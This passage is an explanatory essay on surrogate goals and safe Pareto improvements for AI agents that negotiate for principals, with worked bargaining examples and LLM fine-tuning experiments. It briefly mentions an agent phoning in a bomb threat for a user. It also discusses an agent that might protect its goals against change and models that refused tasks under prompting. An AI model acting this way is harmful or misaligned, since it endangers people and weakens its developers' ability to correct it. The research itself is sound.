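Desai and Riedl are more optimistic about preventing such threats. They discuss a scenario in which a student asks an AI agent for help with a boring class and the agent phones in a bomb threat. To prevent this, they propose training models to reject harmful actions and limiting what models can do through other companies' systems. These measures could reduce threats, but courts would still have to decide who pays when the measures fail.

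Uncertainty about who will be held responsible may also make unlawful threats more effective. A seller who expects to be punished if her program publishes the buyer's medical records has a strong reason to stop it. If she expects the blame to fall on the provider, or on nobody, the buyer has more reason to believe she will let it go ahead.

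## Can a principal redirect threats so that carrying them out does no harm?

A principal can resist a threat by sending an agent who doesn't care about the harm, but the principal still suffers if the threatener goes ahead. A surrogate goal makes the agent also care about something that doesn't matter to the principal, in the hope that people will threaten that instead.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered a similar one. Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goal" in a 2017 blog post. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of Alice, who is afraid of death threats. She makes herself care strongly that nobody creates a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If this works, someone who wants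 her money will threaten to make the sphere rather than to kill her. People can't easily change their own goals in this way, but developers may be able to change an AI agent's.

### Threatening to burn money

Suppose a bookshop owner has a lease that is worth 60 to him and 60 to a rival. She demands it and threatens a smear campaign that would cost her 10 and him 100. His AI agent gives in 70% of the time. Otherwise it refuses because it doubts that she will go through with the campaign, but she always does if it refuses.

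The owner now makes the agent care exactly as much about the rival burning 10 of her own money as about her spending 10 on the campaign. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead and expect the agent to give in just as often.

| | Threat of a smear campaign | Threat to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gives in (70%) | Owner loses 60, rival gains 60 | Owner loses 60, rival gains 60 |
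| Agent refuses (30%) | Owner loses 100, rival loses 10 | Owner loses nothing, rival loses 10 |
| Average | Owner loses 72, rival gains 39 | Owner loses 42, rival gains 39 |

The owner's average loss falls from 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 100 = 72 to 0.7 × 60 = 42. The rival's average gain stays at 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 10 = 39, so she has no reason to object.

A surrogate goal doesn't prevent extortion, so the owner still loses the lease 70% of the time. It helps most when the threatened harm is much worse than giving in. If the campaign would cost the owner 1,000 and the agent still refused 30% of the time, the surrogate goal would cut his average loss from 342 to 42.

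### Will the threatener believe it?

The rival will threaten to burn money only if she believes that the agent cares about it being burned. If she doesn't, she will threaten the smear campaign as before. The owner is then no worse off than without the surrogate goal, because the agent takes real threats just as seriously.

Once an agent has a surrogate goal, it has a reason to hide it, since nobody can exploit a goal they don't know about. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the surrogate goal before adopting it, or building AI systems with one from the start.

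Once the rival has threatened to burn money, the owner would like to tell the agent to ignore the threat. A surrogate goal, like a tough contract, works only if the principal can't cancel it at the last minute.

Yudkowsky argued that the agent might undo the change. Once it really cares about burned money, it has a reason to protect that goal by adopting another surrogate, or to stop caring about burned money. Baumann replies that the agent could also care about keeping its goals as they are, but admits it isn't clear how to do this without blocking useful changes. An agent that chose a policy in advance, instead of judging each decision separately, might not need a new goal. It could take threats to burn money seriously because that policy protects its principal. These are answers in principle, and developers would still have to build such an agent.

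The owner also needs the rival to believe that the agent has the new goal, but doesn't want that goal to change how the agent otherwise behaves. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, notes that people often learn what others care about by watching what they do. An agent that regularly spends money protecting the shop's reputation clearly cares about it. But the owner doesn't want the agent to spend money preventing fires, so the rival will see little evidence that it cares about burned banknotes. The agent could spend a little on this to convince her, but that would waste the owner's money. Baumann hopes that developers will be able to make advanced AI systems' goals visible to everyone, but for now an opponent usually can't verify even an agent's written instructions.

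### Why would the threatener switch?

If the agent responds identically to both threats and both cost the rival 10, the rival has no reason to switch from the smear campaign, so the owner has to give her one. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal. For example, the agent could take a threat by the rival to burn 8 as seriously as a threat to spend 10 on a smear campaign. The rival's average gain would rise from 39 to 39.6, and the owner would still lose only 42 on average.

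A small discount is enough only if the rival is nearly certain that the surrogate goal is real. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that it's fake and the agent will refuse any threat to burn money. She will prefer to burn money only if it costs her less than about 2.7. If she thinks there is a 10% chance, she won't switch even if burning costs her nothing, because her average gain would be 0.9 × 42 = 37.8, compared with 39 from the real threat. To get her to switch, the agent would have to give in to the harmless threat more often than to the real one, and the owner would lose more leases.

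The rival may also believe that the agent cares about burned money but not know how much. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, shows that the agent may then have to make a large concession. Suppose the rival knows how much the agent cares about the shop, but its concern about burned money could easily be 2.7 times higher or lower than her best guess. In one of the model's examples, threatening someone who hardly cares is very bad for her, and she would switch to threatening to burn money only if her best guess were at least about 65% higher than the agent's concern about the shop. With other assumptions, uncertainty could make the surrogate goal a more attractive target, so the size of the problem isn't clear.

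The owner could make the agent more resistant to the real threat instead of rewarding the harmless one. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, mention this option but warn that some threateners may ignore the surrogate goal. If the agent gave in to smear threats 60% of the time instead of 70%, a rival who understood the arrangement would gain only 32 from such a threat, so she would rather threaten to burn money. But if a rival didn't understand the arrangement and threatened a smear campaign anyway, the owner would lose 76 on average instead of 72.

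The rival may also know better than the owner how easy each threat would be for her. She might have a friend at the local newspaper who would help with the campaign. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener who chooses whichever threat is easier for her. The target can make her more likely to choose the harmless one by making it easier on average, but this weakens the target's bargaining position.

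Suppose the two sides settle at the Nash bargaining solution after a fully credible threat. The owner pays half the difference between the harm to him if she carries out the threat and the cost to her, which is (100 − 10)/2 = 45. If carrying it out would cost her only 6, he pays 47.

The next table applies Baumann's formulas to the bookshop. It assumes that the cost of each threat varies independently around its average, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, and that the rival carries out 30% of her threats.

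| How much cheaper burning is on average | Chance that the rival chooses it | Average harm avoided | Average bargaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 76% | 22.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 92% | 27.6 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 98% | 29.5 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 99.8% | 29.9 | 4.0 |

The owner does best with a discount of about 6. Beyond that, he gives up more in bargaining than he gains in protection. If the harm were only a tenth as large, a discount of 6 would cost him about as much as it saved, so the concession is easiest to justify for severe threats.

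A rival could also put more pressure on the agent by threatening both to burn money and to run a smear campaign. Baumann suggests choosing a surrogate goal that can grow with the stakes, so that the rival can threaten to burn more money instead of adding the smear campaign.

A surrogate goal may not help when a threat affects several people. A campaign against the bookshop might also frighten its landlord and its bank. If each of them has a different surrogate goal, the rival would have to make several harmless threats to replace one real one. The targets could coordinate their goals, but Baumann has no clear solution for how. A surrogate goal also doesn't help against a rival who would run the campaign anyway because it brings her customers. She is giving a warning rather than making a threat, and she has no reason to burn money instead.

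### Could it make the agent easier to exploit?

A harmless threat may be much easier to make than a real one. For example, suppose the rival expects to pay 45 in legal penalties if she threatens a smear campaign. This is more than the 39 she would gain, so she leaves the owner alone. But if the law doesn't punish her for threatening to burn her own money, the surrogate goal gives her a profitable threat. The owner then loses 42 on average instead of nothing.

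Baumann argues that a surrogate goal should be as close as possible to "threatener-neutral", meaning that it makes threats neither more nor less attractive. Here, the agent should ignore the burning threat because the rival wouldn't have made the real one. More generally, how much the agent cares about burned money would have to depend on what each threatener could otherwise do. This is probably the weakest of the replies, because the agent may not know the rival's legal risks or what a campaign would cost her, and she has an incentive to exaggerate her ability to hurt the shop.

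The owner may be tempted to exploit the rival too. Since refusing no longer harms him, he might tell the agent to give in to threats to burn money only 20% of the time. The rival would then gain an average of 0.2 × 60 − 0.8 × 10 = 4 from making them. She would do better to return to the smear campaign, which still earns her 39, and the owner would again lose 72.

To avoid this, the agent has to refuse as often as it would if the harm were real. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore argues that principals should adopt surrogate goals before making other bargaining commitments. Unlike a principal who doesn't care about burned money, an agent that already cares about it has a reason not to be too stubborn. But the rival would still need a way to check that the principal hadn't chosen a tougher agent because he knew he would have this protection.

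### Keeping the goal out of ordinary decisions

An agent that cares about burned money might waste the owner's resources on preventing it, for example by campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes. Baumann chose the platinum sphere partly because such an object would almost never appear by chance. A more precise solution is a dormant goal, which becomes active only when someone makes a threat. The agent would then ignore the artist but respond to the rival's threat.

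This reply is stronger than the others because developers can test whether an agent's ordinary decisions change. It still requires the agent to recognise threats, and Baumann notes that these are difficult to distinguish from mutually beneficial trade. For example, a supplier who says she will stop deliveries unless the owner pays her bill may be making an ordinary business demand.

Baumann proposes a bolder version in which carrying out the threat would please the principal. For instance, the agent could treat a donation to the principal's favourite charity as a disaster, but only when someone threatens to make one. Carrying out a refused threat would then do some good. Recognising threats would be even more important in this version, because an agent that mistook an ordinary donation for a threat might try to stop the donation.

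### Why not simply refuse every threat?

The owner could instead tell his agent never to give in. As with a bank's time lock, this deters the rival only if she knows about it before she commits to a threat.

If refusing every threat deters her, he loses nothing, but if she runs the campaign anyway, he loses 100. Refusing is therefore better for him than a surrogate goal, with its average loss of 42, only if the chance that she goes ahead is below 42%. If the harm were 1,000, the chance would have to be below about 4%.

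The rival also has more reason to resist this policy, because it takes away her gain of 39. Baumann warns that threateners may punish people who adopt such policies to discourage others from doing the same. They would target something the owner actually cares about, since he chooses the policy and burned money wouldn't deter him. Refusing may still be a useful defense despite this risk. Baumann suggests adopting a surrogate goal first, so that threateners are already targeting something harmless if a principal later tries a tougher policy.

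The owner could also pay the rival to leave him alone. In the example, any payment between 39 and 72 would be better for both of them than the smear threat, but he would need a good idea of both numbers to choose the payment. Oesterheld and colleagues see it as an advantage of surrogate goals that the principal doesn't have to work out whether someone is likely to make a threat, or whether it would succeed. The owner would still have to judge what each kind of threat would cost the rival.

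### Giving a language model a surrogate goal

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether AI agents built on language models can treat a threat to burn money like a real one. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, and people reviewed each scenario twice and corrected most of them. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its online directory. Each scenario had three versions:

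- In the default threat, the company says that it will spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, at a stated cost to itself.
- In the surrogate threat, it says that it will burn the same amount of its own money.
- In the pointless threat, it says that it will spend the money on something that neither side cares about, such as baking pineapple pizzas.

The models could only give in or refuse. The researchers collected 20 answers for each scenario and compared how often a model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the default one. A model that had given in to the rumours 14 times out of 20 should also give in to the burning about 14 times.

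With only 20 answers per threat, chance would make even a perfect match look imperfect. If a model gave in to both threats exactly 70% of the time, the two observed rates would typically still differ by about 14 percentage points. The researchers therefore subtracted the expected effect of chance from their measure, the average squared difference.

The researchers also had to correct some of the models' ordinary behavior. Some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the test trivial, because an agent that refuses everything already treats both threats alike. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to default ones. The researchers suspect this happens because people in the training text rarely make threats that their targets don't care about. They added instructions and examples explaining when giving in makes sense, and told the models to ignore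 threats that wouldn't harm the user.

They then tried several ways of adding a surrogate goal:

- Prompting. The researchers explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to treat $1,000 burned as a threat exactly like $1,000 spent on harming the user. They included labelled examples, so that the model wouldn't confuse a threat to burn cash with a letter full of cash that happens to be on fire.
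- Fine-tuning. They trained GPT-3.5 on 69 of the scenarios and tested it on the other 32. In the simplest version, they took the model's own answers to default threats and trained it to give the same answers to the matching surrogate threats. They also trained it to keep its usual responses to default threats and to refuse pointless ones.
- The three-step method. The model first decides whether a text contains a threat to burn money. If it does, the model rewrites the text so that the threatener spends the same amount on a more ordinary threat. It then responds to the rewritten text. Each step takes place in a separate conversation.

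The separate conversations matter because a model that knows a threat is harmless may be less willing to give in. In the last step, the model sees only what looks like an ordinary threat, so if the first two steps work perfectly, it must respond as it normally would. The researchers also tried fine-tuning a model to do the rewriting.

### Which method worked best?

Fine-tuning matched the models' ordinary responses most closely, and the three-step method came a close second. Prompting did much worse with every model. The table summarises the results, including those for situations without threats.

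| | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Three-step method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between surrogate and default threats | Poor | Best | Nearly as good |
| Effect on responses to default threats | Substantial | Little or none | Little or none |
| Effect on giving in to pointless threats | Varied between models | Generally no increase | Generally no increase |
| Typical change in decisions outside threats | A bit over 5% with written reasoning, over 10% without | About 9% | 1–5% |

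Oesterheld and colleagues also measured how the model's behavior changed when nobody was making a threat. They used another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn. In 266 of them, someone planned to burn it, and in the other 950 it would burn by accident. The model could either try to save the money or do something else. The goal was for it to make the same choice as before, because saving money from a fire is often sensible.

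The three-step method had the fewest side effects because in most situations the model finds no threat to burn money and responds to the original text as usual. The figure for fine-tuning comes from models that also received the surrogate-goal prompt, so the training may not have caused all of the change.

Neither fine-tuning nor the three-step method changed scores much on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Prompting made Claude 3 Opus do much worse, apparently because it refused to answer more often, but didn't hurt GPT-4's scores. It did make GPT-4 far more likely to refuse to say whether it agreed with statements about goals and values.

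Fine-tuning a model on its own answers worked better than fine-tuning it on answers from the more capable GPT-4. This makes sense because the aim was to preserve the model's existing behavior, not to make it a better negotiator.

### From a test to a real negotiation

These results show that developers could make language models respond to a harmless threat much as they would to a real one. But the models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may follow a simple prompt more reliably or need different instructions. In tests of the three-step method, GPT-3.5 also refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers.

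The scenarios also made the rewriting fairly easy, because each had a clear real threat to match the harmless one and the agent could only give in or refuse. In a real negotiation, a shop owner might respond to a smear campaign with his own advertisements, and Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the equivalent response to burning money is unclear. A real threat may also draw in a third party who wouldn't care about burned money.

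No one played the threatener in the experiment, so it couldn't test whether she would believe in the surrogate goal, switch to the harmless threat or raise her demands. The researchers suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat. This is especially important because the models were originally prone to giving in to pointless threats. If an agent will hand over a lease to stop someone baking pizzas, a rival can exploit it without threatening a smear campaign or relying on a surrogate goal.

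## Can both sides make conflict between their agents less costly without agreeing who should win?

Two principals may both want to avoid a costly clash between their agents and still fail to agree on a compromise, because each thinks its own agent would win. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) illustrate this with two imaginary countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with large oil reserves. Each country leaves its decision to an agent, Alice or Bob, whose judgment it trusts more than its own.

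If only one agent demands the desert, that agent's country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each country gets 1. If both do, there is a war and each country loses 3. Aliceland may expect Bob to back down, while Bobbesia expects Alice to. Each country then expects to get 2, but they have only 2 to share, so no treaty would satisfy both. Even a country that doubts its agent would win has a reason to seem confident, because it may then get a better treaty.

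A safe Pareto improvement avoids this dispute. It changes how agents play a game so that every principal does at least as well as in the original game, however the agents would have played it. The countries don't have to agree on who would have won or how likely a war was.

### A clash without armies

In the full version of the story, the Demand Game, each agent also decides whether to raise an army. The table lists Aliceland's payoff first.

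| | Bob demands, with army | Bob yields, with army | Bob demands, no army | Bob yields, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice demands, with army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Alice yields, with army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Alice demands, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Alice yields, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country with an army can invade one without, so Alice does better with an army whatever Bob does. The same is true for Bob, so both raise armies and may end up at war.

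Oesterheld and Conitzer propose that both countries forbid armies and tell their agents to treat a clash without armies as if it were a war. The next table compares the payoffs.

| | Original game, with armies | New game, as the agents see it | New game, what the countries get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Alice demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bob demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
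| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Two assumptions make this change safe:

- Agents never choose a strictly dominated action, meaning one that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does. Removing such actions doesn't change how the agents play.
- Agents play two games in the same way if the games have the same structure. This means that someone could turn one game into the other by renaming the actions and rescaling each side's payoffs.

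The assumption about dominated actions implies that Alice and Bob would play the original game as if the options without armies didn't exist. The remaining game has the same structure as the new one, so they make the same demands in both. If Bob would have backed down before, he still does, and Aliceland still gets 2. The only real difference is that a war becomes a harmless clash worth 1 to each country.

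Neither country needs to estimate how often that would happen. But if, for example, each agent would demand the desert a quarter of the time, the countries would go to war one time in 16. Each country would average 0.75 in the original game and 1 in the new one.

Simply banning armies wouldn't be safe. If the agents knew that a clash was really worth 1 to each country, each agent would do better to demand the desert, whatever the other did. Both would demand it, and a country that would otherwise have won 2 would get only 1. The agents have to treat the clash as a disaster so that they still have a reason to back down.

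Each country's instructions must also depend on the other's, because Bob could invade if only Alice gave up her army. Each country can tell its agent to play the new game if the other agent has matching instructions, and otherwise to demand the desert with an army. This is a program equilibrium, like those in which programs read each other's code and cooperate only if it matches their own.

One principal can sometimes make a safe improvement alone. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource and must each choose between two projects. By default, the first robot steals from the resource and the second guards it. The first principal can forbid its robot to steal while having it value the projects as before. The second robot then stops guarding. The principals' payoffs rise from 2 and 4 to 3 and 5 if both robots would have chosen the first project, and from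 4 and 2 to 5 and 3 if both would have chosen the second.

The first principal might want to go further and order its robot to choose the second project, but Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the other principal may refuse to give in to such pressure, perhaps to protect its reputation or out of a sense of fairness. That principal would have no similar reason to resist a change that helps both sides.

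### Do agents play similar games in the same way?

Game theorists widely accept that players avoid dominated actions, at least when nobody can make further commitments and the game isn't repeated. It is more doubtful that agents ignore what the actions are called and what happened in the past. Schelling showed that people can coordinate on a focal point, an option that stands out for reasons other than its payoffs.

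Suppose Alice has always backed down when armies faced each other but never at a conference table. In the original game, Bob would have demanded the desert and Bobbesia would have got 2. Under the new instructions, Alice doesn't back down, both agents demand the desert, and Bobbesia gets only 1. The change makes Bobbesia worse off, so it isn't safe.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest treating such context as extra information, separate from the game, which consists only of the actions and payoffs. When the context matters, either the assumption doesn't apply, or the countries must translate the context along with the actions, for example by telling Alice to treat the conference as she would a military standoff. This preserves the theory, but the countries must still work out which context matters, which is hard.

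They also show that agents could satisfy both assumptions. Each agent could have a book with one page for every possible game structure. The agent would cross out dominated actions, find the page that matches the remaining game and do what it recommends, so the actions' names would make no difference.

Real agents may be less consistent. *Framing the Game* (2025) cites several studies in which people's choices in a prisoner's dilemma depended on how researchers described the game. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem in AI models. When the researchers called the actions Cooperate and Defect, the larger models always or nearly always cooperated, even with rescaled payoffs. When they renamed the actions Circle and Square, all four models played an inconsistent mixture of the two.

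In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), even the letter used to label an action affected what models chose. They favored the action labelled A, whether it was listed first or second. Stating the model's beliefs about its opponent in the prompt greatly reduced this bias.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026) found that most models defected in 490 prisoner's dilemmas that gave only the payoffs, but that adding a story could make them more cooperative. Cooperating is a dominated action in that game, so this is also evidence against the assumption that agents avoid dominated actions. But the models may have cared about consequences in the story that the payoffs left out. In a coordination game, they matched each other's choices 85% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers attribute this to focal points.

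Principals can reduce the risk by keeping the original names where possible and testing their agents on both versions of a game. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) proposes a benchmark that repeatedly gives a model the same payoffs under different descriptions and compares how often the model chooses each action.

### Playing for tokens

The Demand Game solution requires each country to verify that the other's agent treats a harmless clash as a war. That is difficult with a person and, for now, with a language model. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, therefore looked for improvements that rely only on promises people can check afterwards by watching what each side does. Courts can enforce such promises, and a party that breaks one may lose its reputation.

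One method is a token game, in which the moves have no effect by themselves. Both sides first promise what they will do in the real game after each possible result of the token game. Each side then writes an action on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers at the same time. This method doesn't require changing an agent's preferences, and the principals can even play the token game themselves.

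*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with a game of chicken in which the second side can also concede. Conceding gives the first side 8 and the second side 0. The second side always does better by swerving, so it would never concede by default. But the combined payoff from conceding is 8, compared with 6 if only one side dares or both swerve.

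In the token game, each payoff v becomes

0.5v + 2.5

The table shows what each side gets and how they keep their promises.

| Choices | Original payoffs | Token payoffs | What the two sides then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Really dare with probability 5/12, and otherwise both swerve |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | The second concedes and the first pays it 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | The second concedes and the first pays it 5 |
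| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | The second concedes and the first pays it 4 |

Nobody does worse in any row. If each side were sure of winning 5, neither would accept a fixed compromise that gave it less, so the compromise would have to pay out 10 in total, and the two sides' combined payoff is never more than 8. Both can accept the token game because whoever would have won still gets 5.

Reducing the penalty for a crash from 9 to 2 shouldn't make people dare more often, because the benefits of daring shrink too. Compared with swerving, daring in the original game gains 2 if the other side swerves and loses 10 if the other side dares. In the token game, it gains 1 or loses 5. In both games, daring is worthwhile only if the chance that the other side will dare is below one in six.

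Token games can also work without payments. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2025 example, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. If one sends its navy to the disputed part and the other relies on diplomacy, the first gets 5 and the second gets 0. They can instead agree to a lottery over claims to the whole seaway, though neither would claim all of it by default. With probability two-thirds, the winner of the token game gets 8 and the loser gets −1, and otherwise these payoffs are reversed. The winner still averages 5, but the loser now averages 2 instead of 0. The countries can use public random numbers or cryptography to prove that the lottery was fair.

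Sauerberg and Oesterheld also studied promises never to take certain actions. These are simpler, but as the ban on armies shows, removing actions can change who wins. Both sides could instead prove what they would have done by default and then replace any wasteful result with a better one. This always offers a safe improvement if the default could be wasteful, but such proof may be hard to provide.

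*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) studies how to tell whether one game is safely better than another. Suppose removing a dominated action turns game A into game B, and doubling B's payoffs and then adding 4 to each turns it into game C. If players treat A like B and B like C, they also treat A like C, so we can compare A and C outcome by outcome without predicting how anyone will play.

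Finding every such conclusion can be computationally very hard when the assumptions about how games are related are arbitrary. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that for a broad class of natural assumptions, including the two used here, simple steps like the one from A to C are enough. A computer can then find the safe improvements efficiently.

### Burning money and selling contracts

Token games work only if the two sides can produce the required payoffs. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) show that promising to burn money sometimes helps. In one example, an outcome worth 4 to the first side and 0 to the second has to become worth 5 and 0. The nearest available outcome gives each side 5, so the second side promises to burn its 5. If it kept the money, it would have a new reason to aim for that outcome, which might change how the two sides play. But in a two-player game that no token game can safely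 improve without burning, burning can help only one side.

Payments are more powerful because they work even when there are no dominated actions to remove. For example, take an ordinary game of chicken, with no option to concede, in which the first side wins 6 instead of 5. A token game with payments can reduce the first side's loss from a crash from 9 to 6 and raise its other payoffs, except for the 6, while leaving the second side's payoffs the same.

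The two sides can also sell a contract to an outsider. Suppose each side in ordinary chicken gets 5 for winning, 1 for losing, 3 if both swerve and −9 if both dare. They agree that if both choose to dare in the token game, they will actually swerve and then each pay 12 to the contract's holder. Each still ends up with −9, so neither has more reason to dare than before, but nobody crashes.

If each side dares one time in six, they clash one time in 36. The contract pays its holder 24 when they do, so it is worth two-thirds. The two sides share that amount in advance, which raises their combined average from 5⅓ to 6. Only the buyer needs to estimate how likely a clash is. The two sides gain from any positive price, so they don't have to agree on the likelihood.

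The buyer would profit from a clash, so it must have no way of causing one. The two sides must also have made no secret commitments that raise the contract's price by making a clash more likely. A high price could make each side think the other is planning to dare, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest keeping the price hidden until after the game.

They then tested how often safe improvements exist, using 350,000 random two-player games with three to nine actions per side. The table doesn't include contracts with outsiders, which they analyzed only in theory. A fixed agreement is a single deal that is at least as good for both sides as anything that could have happened by default.

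| Method | Games with a safe improvement | Games where both sides can gain | Games where both can gain but prefer different improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed agreement | 7.5% | 7.5% | 2.7% |
| Fixed agreement with payments | 10.1% | 10.1% | 5.4% |
| Changing the agents' goals | 6.4% | 6.4% | 0.2% |
| Changing the agents' goals, with payments | 12.1% | 12.1% | 7.4% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% | 3.2% |
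| Token game with burning | 10.6% | 8.0% | 3.2% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% | 8.4% |

In most of the games counted in the 46.3%, only one side can gain. That makes the figure less impressive, because a principal who gains nothing has little reason to go to the trouble of making binding promises. Real conflicts also don't have random payoffs, so safe improvements may be more or less common in them.

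### Which improvement should they choose?

A serious objection is that the two sides can end up bargaining over which safe improvement to choose. In the Demand Game, the countries could use a token game to replace war with an equal split, but they could also agree that Aliceland gets the desert whenever there would have been a war. Aliceland would then get 2 and Bobbesia 0, which is better for both than losing 3. Bobbesia could propose the reverse. If each country insists on its own version, they have no agreement and may still go to war.

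Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how far apart the two sides' interests were in the random games where both could gain but preferred different improvements. With a token game and payments, if one side got its favorite improvement, the other got on average 9% of its own largest possible gain. When the agents' goals were changed without payments, the average was 46%. Payments create more ways to improve on the default and to divide the gain.

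DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution using programs that can read each other's code. In the earlier scheduling example, each program insists on its owner's favorite time (slot 1 for the first person and slot 2 for the second), so there is no meeting, although slot 3 would be worth 1 to each. The researchers add a renegotiation stage to the programs:

1. Each program works out what would happen if both followed their original plans.
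2. If the result would be wasteful, each announces a set of alternatives it would accept, all at least as good for both people.
3. If the sets overlap, a shared rule chooses an outcome from the overlap that nobody could improve for one person without hurting the other, unless it is outside the overlap.
4. If they don't overlap, the programs follow their original plans.

The first person's program can accept slot 3, slot 1 or any lottery between them, since all of these give the second person exactly 1. The second person's program can do the same with slots 3 and 2. Slot 3 is the only option both programs accept, so the meeting goes ahead then. If the second program would also accept slot 1, the rule selects slot 1 instead, and the first person gets 3.

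Announcing a set therefore lets a program accept a modest outcome without giving up the chance of a better one. The set also has to depend on the other program. Otherwise, adding slot 3 for a stubborn opponent might cause the rule to choose slot 3 even when a more generous opponent would have accepted something better.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, everyone prefers programs that guarantee each person at least the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome. This minimum is 1 in both the scheduling example and the ordinary game of chicken with equal prizes. In chicken, it is the payoff for swerving while the other side dares, so no one loses 9 in a clash anymore.

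The guarantee helps much less when failing to agree is no worse than giving in. If a seller and a buyer are haggling over a price between 0 and 100, the seller's worst efficient outcome is a price of 0, which is no better for her than no deal. The researchers also show that people may get no more than the guaranteed minimum, even if their programs renegotiate repeatedly.

People have a reason to accept the minimum because a stubborn opponent who causes a clash gets no more from it than from giving in completely. The shared rule doesn't create another dispute, because each side can offset a rule it dislikes by changing its set of acceptable outcomes. The two sides still have to settle on the same rule, but this is like choosing a common programming language.

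### What the guarantee assumes

The proof requires each side to believe that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. If the opponent's program doesn't renegotiate, it must respond to a program that can renegotiate exactly as it would to the original version. If it does renegotiate, it must not withdraw other acceptable outcomes in response to the added fallback. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider this plausible because the fallback gives the opponent no advantage that would justify becoming tougher.

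But an opponent may not examine a program that carefully. It might instead use a crude rule, such as bargaining harder against anyone willing to renegotiate, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk. The proof also assumes that both sides know each other's payoffs, choose their programs independently and can check exactly how each program would respond to others. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that this transparency could also encourage aggressive commitments by making them more credible.

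The Center on Long-Term Risk has also found a flaw in the published program, which offers the fallback to any opponent that uses the same general kind of program. An opponent can therefore renegotiate more aggressively with little to lose. Making the offer depend on the opponent's behavior seems to fix this, but the researchers still need to confirm it formally.

Another gap, which Oesterheld pointed out, is that the Demand Game solution is compared only with telling Alice to play the original game as well as she can. It is better for Aliceland than that instruction, but it may not be better than every other one, such as always demanding the desert with an army. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to avoid this problem by showing that people would want to add renegotiation to whatever program they had planned to use.

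As with surrogate goals, principals may demand more once conflict is less harmful. Aliceland might replace Alice with someone who never backs down, because a clash is now worth 1 to Aliceland and backing down is worth 0. If Bobbesia expects this, it may refuse to take part in the arrangement. The tougher agent would then make a real war more likely.

The Center on Long-Term Risk is considering two conditions that might prevent this. The weaker one requires a principal to make the same demands whether or not the other side takes part. The stricter one requires the demands the principal would have made if they had known from the start that the other side would refuse. Someone who demands 60% either way meets the weaker condition, but not the stricter one if they would have demanded only 50% without the prospect of a less damaging conflict. It is still unclear which condition an opponent would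 insist on.
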